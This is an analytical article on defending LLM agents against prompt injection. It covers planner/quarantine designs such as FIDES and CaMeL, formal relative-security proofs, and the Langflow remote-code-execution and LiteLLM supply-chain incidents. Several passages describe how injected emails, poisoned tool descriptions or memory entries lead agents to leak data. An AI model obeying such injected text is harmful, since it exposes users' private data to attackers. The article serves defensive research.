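Suppose the user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A policy can allow the planner to act on a yes or no because one bit is too small to hold an injected instruction, although a hostile email can still cause a false calendar entry.

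In tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off, and never with them on. The ordinary agent was also safe once it had labels and policies, but it could then do much less. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
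|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text therefore restores some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies permitted most tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, raised the travel score to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the task was to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

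The absence of successful attacks is good evidence that the policies worked as designed, but that result depends on what counts as an attack. Costa and colleagues didn't count cases where an injection only changed the text of a message, or where the agent sent a Slack message that the policies allowed.

### Fewer approvals, and agents that use a screen

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like the one in the table favour the unprotected agent. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve consequential actions, so an unprotected agent often needs a person's help to finish its task. The researchers therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without any approvals. Running on o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3%, the same agent with labels and policies 35.5%, FIDES 50.1%,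 and PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, 59.1%. By this measure, the guarantees make an agent more useful, because it has to ask for approval only when an action would break a policy.

PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and policies that apply, so that it can avoid steps the policies would block. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a text. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. However, that approval could also cover an eleventh item the user overlooked.

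On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, attackers diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. But the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent could do both without reading anything a stranger had written.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it might meet, such as a cookie banner. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected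 version solved 31 on the first attempt. With five attempts at each task, it solved 62, though someone would have to recognise which attempt had worked.

An attacker cannot add steps to such a plan but may be able to influence which branch it takes. A deceptive element on a web page can make the model that reads the screen produce a false description, and the agent then follows a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of cross-checking that model's output, and attacks got past both. They used no policies on data, because a policy would have access only to a click's coordinates, not to what is on the screen.

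### Why noninterference is too strict

Since no benchmark can include every attack, researchers also look for a definition of security that they can prove an agent satisfies. The classical one is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Let $O(s,a)$ be everything an attacker observes when the user's private data is $s$ and the attacker has sent the text $a$. Noninterference requires that, for every $a$ and every pair $s_1$ and $s_2$,

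$$O(s_1,a)=O(s_2,a)$$

The attacker's observations must not depend on the private data at all. This requirement is reasonable for a program that has no reason to communicate with outsiders, but many assistants are supposed to do so. If Alice wants her assistant to answer meeting requests with her free times, its replies will depend on her private calendar, so it will violate the requirement even when it works as intended.

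One alternative is an exception for each task that lists what the agent may disclose, but somebody has to write each one. FIDES uses a weaker standard called explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying private data into a message but doesn't cover what an attacker might infer from the agent's choice of actions. Dongol shows how this can fail with a plan that queries the quarantined model and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither number is private, so both messages pass the label check. But an injection can make the answer depend on Alice's notes, so the attacker learns something about them. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent such leaks.

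### Relative security

Dongol's own proposal, from November 2026, lets the task determine what the agent may disclose. He compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, the code that allows or denies each tool call. The reference agent differs only in that its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent counts as relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. The idea comes from research on Spectre, which compares a processor that guesses which instructions to run next with one that executes its instructions in order.

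In a slightly simplified form, with $R$ for what the attacker observes of the reference agent, the definition requires that for every $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$\exists a:\ O(s_1,a)\neq O(s_2,a)\ \Longrightarrow\ \exists a':\ R(s_1,a')\neq R(s_2,a')$$

If an attacker can use some text to tell two versions of the private data apart, the attacker must also be able to tell them apart when facing the incorruptible agent, possibly with different text.

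Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number in the web address. If the model in the leaky summariser follows the instruction, the attacker receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, whatever the email contains, so the leaky summariser isn't relatively secure. In the fenced summariser, the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the request, so nothing reaches the attacker.

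Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email doesn't request a meeting but contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the agent follows it. Relative security does not count this as a leak, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by requesting a meeting. If the agent also holds a password reset code from another task and sends it when the email asks, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

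The meeting example shows that relative security doesn't require the agent to follow Alice's instructions. She wanted only people who request meetings to see her calendar, and the agent sent it to someone who hadn't requested one. This counts as harmless under the definition because anyone could have requested a meeting.

A plan can also withdraw the agent's sending tool at a chosen point. If the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret before losing the tool, instructions injected in the email can make it send the secret. Withdrawing the tool between the email and the secret is still too late, because the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier session. The plan rules out every such leak only if it withdraws the tool before the agent receives any untrusted text.

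**Approving a tool or an exact message.** A fence doesn't help when the agent has to send something after reading an email. Suppose Alice approves the agent's next use of the sending tool, intending it for a particular reply. If the model obeys an injected instruction before sending her reply, the injected message uses up her approval. The attacker gets her private data, and the monitor blocks her reply. If she approves the exact message instead, an injected message goes through only if it is identical.

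Even then, a little information can leak to an attacker who can time messages. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected copy goes out one step earlier than planned, which reveals the match. Dongol's security proof for exact approval therefore covers only attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their timing.

The definition can be too permissive. If the task lets an attacker submit one guess at a secret and learn whether it is right, then for any two secrets, some guess tells them apart. The definition therefore treats an injection that sends the attacker the whole secret as adding nothing to what the task already allows. A stricter version rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret.

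### The fence theorem

The fenced summariser is one case of a general theorem. Suppose the monitor withdraws a set of tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. The agent is then relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these assumptions:

- Injected instructions can call only tools in that set.
- Nothing later in the run gives those tools back.
- Each injection is a single tool call, not a longer program.
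- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, so they don't depend on private data or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing or the calls the monitor refuses.

Within these limits, the attacker decides which texts the model treats as instructions and when it follows them, and an injected call may include any private data in the agent's memory.

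The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real agent tries an injected call, the monitor blocks it without any visible effect, and the reference agent waits. Every other step comes from the plan, and both agents take it identically. The attacker therefore sees the same thing in both cases. This argument also satisfies the stricter definition. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem further assumes that the model doesn't keep following injections forever, which would prevent the plan from continuing.

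Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant the seL4 team used, has checked the theorem and Dongol's verdicts on 25 example agents. The full development is about 31,600 lines long, and Claude models helped write the proofs.

An attacker may still learn something from the number of messages. The definition compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between consecutive reads, so it can miss a leak when a secret determines whether a message is sent. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent is useful, since a monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure.

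### What the guarantees leave out

Relative security requires a plan to compare against. The inbox agent from the beginning has no plan, because its model picks each tool after reading the previous result. Such agents are common, and the theorem can't apply to them unless they are redesigned. FIDES does cover these agents, but it provides a different guarantee. The planner can take consequential actions only while its context is still trusted.

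The theorem also covers only leaks, and an email can make an agent delete files or resign on the user's behalf without revealing anything private to the attacker. The policies in CaMeL and FIDES can block such actions, but how well they do so depends on how well they are written. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper mostly by researchers at NVIDIA, discuss the policy CaMeL used for bank transfers in AgentDojo. It requires that the recipient, but not the amount, come from the user. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a hostile web page can inflate the sum and the policy will allow the payment.

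Poisoned tools are another gap, because FIDES and PRUDENTIA treat tool descriptions as trusted. An instruction in a malicious tool's description therefore reaches the planner directly. The fence can help if the agent's designers treat the descriptions as untrusted text, but the monitor then has to withdraw tools before the agent has done anything. In Dongol's model of such an attack, blocking the server that supplied the bad description was not enough, because the injected instruction used a different server's email tool. The fence had to withdraw every tool except the one for writing to the recipient Alice had named.

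None of these designs checks that the plan matches what the user meant. The planner is also a language model, and it can misread a request even without an attack.

The trusted base is also large, since it includes the interpreter, the monitor, the policies and every label. CaMeL's interpreter runs a subset of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of that language, such as exceptions that change the order of execution, make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a simpler language made for the purpose. A wrong label can defeat the design even if the code has no bugs. The agent has to treat even the user's own calendar as untrusted if it accepts invitations from outsiders, as in the PleaseFix attack on the Comet browser.

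Memory can break the guarantee in a similar way. In 2024 a security researcher showed that a hostile web page could store an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it send the user's later messages to the attacker. A design that restores an agent's tools at the start of each conversation fails against this attack, because the stored instruction is loaded into the new context. The fix is to treat loading memory as reading untrusted text.

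### What the guarantees cost

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating an agent from outside text also blocks legitimate information. They are right, since an agent that can't act on emails can't pay a refund even when the email approving it is genuine.

But many tasks don't need this kind of information. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. Almost all the office tasks can use a fixed sequence, but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks can't. FIDES can handle some of the 20 or so tasks that can't with a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model.

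Xiang and colleagues think such figures make fixed plans look better than they are. They cite a count of only six AgentDojo tasks that require the agent to change its plan or policies, and consider this a defect of the benchmark. In real work, an agent may find that the web service it planned to use has moved to a new address. When it repairs a program, each failed test determines what it should look at next, and no planner can list every branch beforehand. Fixed policies have the same problem. For example, a rule that the recipient of a payment must come from the user's own words stops the agent from paying a bill in an email, even when the user asks it to.

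The paper concludes that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans and permissions, which means untrusted text can influence both. To limit that influence, it proposes having a model judge each change from a structured description, such as a request to replace one web address with another, without seeing the raw text behind it. The paper acknowledges that relying on a model's judgment rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aims instead to make attacks require more effort. It doesn't test this design, so it is unclear how much an attacker could still achieve through the structured description.

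For narrower agents, the better answer to the objection is often to move the approval to a protected source. In the earlier refund example, department heads record their approvals in a protected database. A fixed plan can look up the refund there and, if it is approved, pay it using the amount and bank account in the same record. A hostile email can then at most make the agent pay a refund that a department head really approved.

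## How fast published exploits spread and how fast updates arrive

A patch or a safer design protects only the agents that run it. Many people run agent software on their own machines and may not update it for weeks, while attackers can read an advisory the day it comes out. Security companies often say that attackers can now start exploiting a flaw within hours of its disclosure. A flaw in Langflow, an open-source framework for building agents, is a well-documented example.

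### The Langflow flaw

Langflow users build an agent or chatbot by connecting boxes in a diagram, called a flow. Each box contains Python code that the server runs. An owner can make a flow public so that anyone with the link can chat with it without logging in. The server provides this access through an endpoint, an address that accepts requests from other programs. Anyone can send a request there to make the server build and run a public flow.

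The endpoint also accepted a replacement flow in the request. The server ran it instead of the saved flow, along with any Python code inside it, so an attacker didn't need to mislead a model. As OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) explains, a stranger who knew the identifier of one public flow could run any program on the server with a single request. With Langflow's default settings, they didn't need an identifier, because the server gave administrator access to anyone who asked, which let them create a public flow.

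The flaw has the number CVE-2026-33017. These are the main events of 2026, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | A security company describes the flaw on its blog |
| 25 February | Another researcher reports it to Langflow |
| 10 March | Langflow's developers add a fix to the public source code |
| 17 March, 20:05 | GitHub's database publishes the advisory |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First recorded attack |
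| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying passwords and keys |
| 25 March | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists the flaw as exploited |
| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies to deal with it |
| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9, which contains the fix |

A year earlier, Langflow had fixed another flaw with the same underlying mistake, CVE-2025-3248. A different endpoint, meant for checking code, ran any Python it received, and the developers fixed it by requiring a login. That patch left the new flaw in place, and the researcher who reported the new flaw found it by starting from the patch. In HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017*, he describes searching the code for other routes by which a stranger's text could reach the same dangerous operation. Requiring a login wouldn't work for the new flaw because visitors to a public chatbot don't have one, so the server had to stop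 accepting flows from them.

### The first 25 hours

*CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, describes the attacks. Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig set up honeypots, which are servers that exist only to attract attackers and record what they do. The first requests came from four addresses within about 35 minutes and were nearly identical. They only tested whether the server would run a command, and probably came from one person using an automated scanner. From about hour 21, other attackers used their own scripts to look for password files, and one tried to install another program from a server prepared in advance. Shortly before hour 25, an attacker copied a honeypot's environment variables, which on a real Langflow server usually include database passwords and keys for AI services.

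SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that Sysdig rules out curious researchers as the attackers, because researchers don't normally try to install further programs. But the six addresses the attacks came from may represent only two operators, and the stolen secrets came from honeypots, so the data can't show how many real servers anyone broke into. Sysdig also couldn't have recorded attacks from before its honeypots existed. The 20-hour figure may also be slightly misleading, because the researcher who reported the flaw says the advisory was first published on 16 March, a day before it appeared in GitHub's database.

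The advisory contained a complete working demonstration of the attack, which also appears in the copy in OSV's database, last changed eleven minutes after publication. So when Sysdig emphasises that no public exploit code existed at the time, it can only mean that nobody had published the code separately. *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) had also outlined the attack five weeks earlier. Attackers therefore had much less work to do than Sysdig's account suggests. Nobody has reported attacks from those five weeks, perhaps because attackers follow official advisories more closely than company blogs, or perhaps only because nobody was looking for them.

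### A fix that wasn't in the fixed version

The public exploit still worked against Langflow 1.8.2 when Engelberg and Ouzan tested it on 26 March (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026), although the release notes mentioned a fix and the main US vulnerability database listed that version as safe. The developers then confirmed that the first fixed version would be 1.9.0, which had not yet been released. Until then, the researchers recommended a nightly build, an automatically built test version that most companies would hesitate to use for real work.

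CISA had listed the flaw the day before. GCVE (2026) gives 8 April as the deadline for federal agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the product. Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 five days after that deadline and 27 days after the advisory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a page developers use to check their software for known flaws, still listed no solution on 17 May, more than a month after the announcement.

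In June, a new advisory described the same kind of attack through the same endpoint. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) lists 1.9.0 and 1.9.1 among the affected versions and 1.9.2 as the fixed version. The first repair may have been incomplete, or a later change may have undone it. Users who had installed the long-awaited version in April needed another update two months later.

### What a negative time to exploit means

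Mandiant, Google's incident response company, reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, 2026). According to Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the negative figure means that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

A mean of −7 days doesn't imply that most attacks start before the patch. Suppose attackers first use four flaws 40 days before the patch and six others 15 days after it. The mean is

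$$\frac{4\times(-40)+6\times 15}{10}=-7$$

although the majority of first attacks came after the patch. The figure also covers only flaws that somebody exploited.

More importantly, a negative mean can't show that publication causes attacks. Attackers who use a flaw before anyone has announced it did not learn about it from the announcement. If they find more flaws by themselves, the mean falls, even if just as many attackers rely on advisories. If anything, the −7 days is evidence against keeping flaws secret, though some people quote it as a reason to do so.

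The same problem affects a figure from VulnCheck, the company that criticised Anthropic's bug-finding programme. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 28.96% of the flaws in its 2025 data on or before the day the CVE record appeared. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some of these flaws had a public advisory before they received a CVE number, so not all of them were secret.

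VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives newer figures and a breakdown of the delays:

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before CVE publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

The second row is the most relevant to the claim that exploits spread quickly after a flaw is published. It lists almost as many flaws for six months of 2026 as for all of 2025, so quick attacks after publication seem to have become more common. But more than 60% of the exploited flaws in 2026 had been public for over a month before the first known attack. The median delay was 80 days, down from 120. Sysdig cites a 2024 median of only hours from another project, the Zero Day Clock. The two medians differ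 so much that they must measure different things, and neither should be quoted as the time a typical user has to update.

### Does publication bring more attackers?

A better test follows the same flaw before and after publication, as Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș did in *Before We Knew It* (2012), using records from millions of computers. For flaws that attackers were already using in secret, attacks increased up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since people often disclose a flaw because attacks on it have become noticeable. Still, an increase that large is hard to explain without publication.

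Recent cases fit this on a smaller scale. Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the July 2025 patch, and three more afterwards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google's threat researchers describe a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that one group was exploiting within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within seven days.

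### Why most published flaws see no known attack

But attackers ignore far more flaws than they exploit. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws newly known to be exploited was 1.4% of the number of CVE records published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

This ratio only approximates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw. Nearly a third of the exploited flaws were more than a year old, so the two counts largely concern different flaws, and nobody sees every attack. Compared with the previous six months, the number of exploited flaws grew by 10%, while the number of recorded flaws, often recorded with the help of AI, grew by 45%. The ratio therefore fell even though attackers were exploiting slightly more flaws, so its fall doesn't mean there is less danger. In June, an association of security response teams expected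 about 66,000 CVE records for the whole year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). The total passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

Publishing exploit code doesn't usually lead to attacks. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the flaws recorded in 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of all the flaws recorded that year by the end of December. Much of the AI-written exploit code doesn't work or is fake. According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers reject a supposed exploit on GitHub is that it contains no exploit code.

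Agent frameworks show the same pattern, except for Langflow. Google counted 782 flaws in agent frameworks in 2026 but could confirm attacks on only a handful of all AI-related flaws. It had seen no attacks on AI infrastructure that exploited a flaw before its disclosure. The known attacks on this kind of software therefore fit the claim that attacks follow publication. VulnCheck listed more exploited flaws than Google, with 28 in AI products in the first half of the year, perhaps because it also counts attacks on its own honeypots.

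By August, *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) had listed twelve exploited flaws in Langflow alone, eleven of them first seen in attacks that year. Langflow servers are often reachable from the internet, hold keys to other services, and in these cases often required no password. The 1.4% is an average that includes flaws in obscure programs no attacker would bother with, so it should not reassure a company that runs a Langflow server.

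### A code exploit and an injection text

A working code exploit succeeds almost every time on a vulnerable copy of the software. Langflow's advisory reports six successes in six runs. If an attacker can reach $N$ servers and a share $u$ of them still run the vulnerable version, the exploit takes over about $uN$ of them. The share $u$ is close to 1 the day after an advisory and falls as people update. A server with the correct fix is safe from that exploit however often the attacker tries.

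An injection text that misleads agents with probability $p$ succeeds against about $pN$ of the $N$ agents that read it. That share may be small, but the agents don't have to run the same program or even the same model, since attacks that work on one model often work on others. A success rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether an injection or a software exploit does more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit can reach 1,000 Langflow servers, 900 of them unpatched, and an injection that works 2% of the time reaches 100,000 inboxes read by agents. The exploit takes over 900 servers, and the injection misleads about 2,000 agents.

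An administrator can look up whether Langflow 1.8.2 is vulnerable to a particular exploit, although Langflow's users first got the wrong answer. But retraining an agent's model usually only lowers $p$, the chance that a given injection text works, so there is usually no version of the agent in which that text has stopped working for good.

A firewall protects an unpatched server by blocking strangers' requests, but it lets through emails that an agent behind it is supposed to read. An attacker can also combine prompt injection with a code exploit, because an injected instruction might lead an agent on a company's private network to send the exploit to a server that outsiders can't reach.

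### The poisoned LiteLLM packages

Attackers can also hide malicious code in software that victims install themselves. Many agent projects depend on LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers who had gained the ability to publish under the project's name uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The added code sent login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets to the attackers. One version included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if the user never ran LiteLLM. PyPI blocked the packages within hours.

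Anyone whose software fetched the newest version of LiteLLM during those hours got the malware, including people who had never heard of LiteLLM but had installed something else that needed it. The attackers therefore didn't have to scan the internet for vulnerable machines. LiteLLM also had no programming mistake for a bug-hunter to find beforehand, because the attackers added the malicious code themselves.

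The attack hit the people who updated fastest. A team that waits a few days before installing any new release would have avoided it, because others would have noticed the malware first. The same delay would leave a Langflow server open to attackers who arrived within a day. Teams can reduce this conflict by delaying routine releases and installing security fixes immediately, but they need reliable advisories to tell the two apart. They can also pin every library to an exact version, so that it changes only when somebody decides to update it.

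### Hosted agents and self-run agents

Whoever operates the server decides when an update arrives. When OpenAI retrains the agent in its Atlas browser or Superhuman closes a leak in its email assistant, the company can change the service for all its customers without requiring them to read an advisory or install anything. Users are therefore protected very soon after a fix is finished, which is an advantage over most older software.

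Writing the fix can still take a long time, as it did with Perplexity's Comet browser. Customers of a hosted agent can't protect themselves by updating early, and they may never learn about a flaw. A company can also stop hosting the product. DataStax's *Astra DB Serverless release notes* record that it removed its hosted version of Langflow on 9 April 2026 and suggested the open-source version instead. Customers who switched to that version became responsible for updating Langflow while a critical fix was still pending.

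Organisations that run their own software are slow to update it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the roughly 13,000 organisations in Verizon's yearly study of data breaches had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. That median presumably covers only the flaws that were completely fixed, so the typical flaw probably stayed open longer, since about three quarters remained at least partly open.

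Verizon attributes the delays to the growing number of flaws that need attention. Its data ends in October 2025, before AI tools began to find flaws in large numbers, so the delays may have grown since. US federal agencies now have stricter rules. According to Garrity, a directive called BOD 26-04 recommends patching in as little as three days when there are factors such as known attacks or internet exposure.

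There is less data on agent frameworks. In August, Reiter and colleagues could still see hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet. In April, an attacker had broken into one of their honeypots through the flaw that Langflow fixed in 2025, which suggests that attackers still find the old exploit worth trying. Maintainers of MCP servers took an average of 37 days to repair a published flaw, and any delay by users in installing the fix adds to that.

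Updates also break things. Langflow's *Release notes* for version 1.13 tell users with automatic login to prepare an account with a password before they upgrade, and include instructions for anyone who gets locked out. The same version removes two database components. Replacing automatic login improves security, because that default had made the March attack easier. But an administrator who expects an upgrade to stop a working chatbot has a reason to put it off. Separate security updates that change nothing else would remove that reason, but they would mean more work for the developers.

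### How a patch reveals the flaw

A patch has to change the vulnerable code, and anyone can compare the old version with the new one. In Langflow's case, the recommended fix removed one input from one function. A reader of that change can infer that the input was dangerous, trace what the server did with it in the old code, and send a request that uses it. The fix was in the public source code a week before the advisory.

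Keeping the source code secret makes it harder to work out an attack from a patch, but doesn't prevent it. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues built software that compared Microsoft programs before and after a patch and produced working attacks on the old versions, in some cases within minutes. Their method handled only certain kinds of flaw. Language models can read many more kinds of change, and Google's researchers think this may be one reason attacks on published flaws are growing. By Google's count, the number of published flaws attacked each month rose from about 2.5 in 2025 to 7 in 2026, while the number of undisclosed flaws attacked rose from 8 to 11.

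Attackers can even use a patch to find flaws it doesn't fix, by searching the code for the same mistake, as the researcher who reported the Langflow flaw did.

### The dispute over publishing details

Langflow's developers at first closed the researcher's report without publishing an advisory. He objected that without a CVE number, automatic tools would not alert Langflow's users, and projects built on it would have no way to track the flaw. This is the strongest reason to publish, because a skilled attacker can find the flaw once the fix is in public code, so withholding an advisory mainly keeps the information from users.

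Publishing a complete exploit is harder to justify, because the people who scanned Sysdig's honeypots needed only to adapt a request already in the advisory. But the exploit also helped defenders. Engelberg and Ouzan used it to discover that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. Without a working test, users would have had to trust release notes that were wrong. Security companies also use exploits to write rules that detect attacks.

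Researchers often compromise by delaying the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a vendor 90 days to produce a patch. Without a deadline, some vendors would never fix anything. If the vendor meets it, the team waits another 30 days before explaining the flaw, so that users can update. The delay helps most with complicated flaws, which an attacker might need weeks to work out without the explanation. It might have helped little with Langflow, because knowing the endpoint's name and that it ran submitted code was nearly enough to build the attack.

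The advisory's timing did more damage here than its level of detail. Langflow published it when a fix existed in the source code but not in any stable release, so even administrators who read it within minutes had no ordinary update to install. They could still block access to the endpoint, as Sysdig advised, and a measure like this is worth including in every advisory published before its patch. Publishing the advisory with version 1.9 would have given users a chance to update before the attacks began.

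### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union has turned parts of this into law through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, which applies to software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027, but companies have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, including attacks on products already on the market.

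A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and are not public. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

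From December 2027, manufacturers must assess their products' risks and, based on that assessment, deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates throughout a support period. This period must last at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Where it suits the product, updates must install automatically by default, and users must be able to opt out. Security updates must be separate from new features where technically feasible, which would help administrators who fear that an upgrade will break a chatbot.

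The Act requires manufacturers to publish information about a flaw once an update is available, though in justified cases they may wait until users have had the chance to install it. Langflow published information about its flaw before an update was available.

The Act doesn't cover all agents. It generally excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and organisations that support such projects for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers. It also mostly excludes agents that people use only through a website, although it does cover online services that a product needs to function.

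The Act also doesn't mention prompt injection. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and every developer of a general-purpose agent knows that injections sometimes succeed. Read literally, the rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities could keep all such agents off the market. The reference to a risk assessment probably allows a less drastic reading, in which the developer has to show that a successful injection can't do much harm.

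## Limiting the damage of flaws that remain

To show that a successful injection can't do much harm, a developer has to assume that an attacker has already misled the model, and then work out what the agent could do. Training and filters lower the probability $p$ that an attack succeeds. Containment leaves $p$ alone and lowers $L$, the loss when an attack does succeed. The expected loss from one attack is

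$$p\times L$$

Halving the probability $p$ that an attack succeeds reduces the expected loss as much as halving the damage $L$ it would cause, but nobody knows $p$ for the next attack. A developer may measure 0.2% in tests and then face an email that an attacker has refined until it works half the time. If the agent can spend at most 500 from its user's account, the loss is at most 500 in either case. The limit has to apply to total spending, because a cap of 500 on each payment doesn't help much against an attacker who gets the agent to make a hundred payments.

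### The inbox agent with fewer rights

Least privilege is the old rule that a program should have only the rights its job requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC's version for agents adds that an agent should have those rights for the shortest time possible. A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files, devices and network addresses its owner has made available. The operating system usually enforces these limits, whatever commands the program runs.

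Suppose the inbox agent runs on its owner's laptop with all the owner's permissions and has a key that gives it full access to the mail account. To summarise new mail and answer urgent messages, it doesn't need ten years of archived mail, the ability to delete anything, or the files on the laptop. So the owner moves it into a sandbox without personal files, where it can reach the mail account only through a small relay program. The relay keeps the real key and passes on only certain requests.

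| Attacker's aim | With full rights | With reduced rights |
|---|---|---|
| Read old contracts in the archive | Succeeds | Fails, because the relay shows only the past week |
| Send private mail to a stranger | Succeeds | Fails, but leaves an unsent draft |
| Delete the mailbox | Succeeds | Fails, because the relay refuses deletions |
| Read or wipe files on the laptop | Succeeds | Fails, because the sandbox doesn't contain them |
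| Send a contact a false message in the owner's name | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Leave an urgent email out of the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The sandbox protects only the laptop. The mail is on the provider's servers, and an agent with an unrestricted key can delete it from inside any sandbox, which is why the relay is necessary.

In this example the relay sends messages only to saved contacts and keeps all other replies as drafts. If it let the agent reply to anyone who writes, an attacker could ask for private data and receive it in the reply. Under this rule, a plumber who isn't in the address book has to wait for the owner to send the reply. An attacker who has taken over a contact's account can still get the past week's mail.

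### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most users won't draw up such a table for every set of tools they connect. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a shorter test. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails.

Blocking the routes an agent could use to send data to an attacker usually reduces its usefulness the least, according to Willison (2026), and vendors have fixed most of the cases he has collected this way. Finding every route is hard, since loading an image or opening a link can also send data out. Researchers have repeatedly found routes that a vendor's restrictions still allowed, such as an approved service that the attacker could also use.

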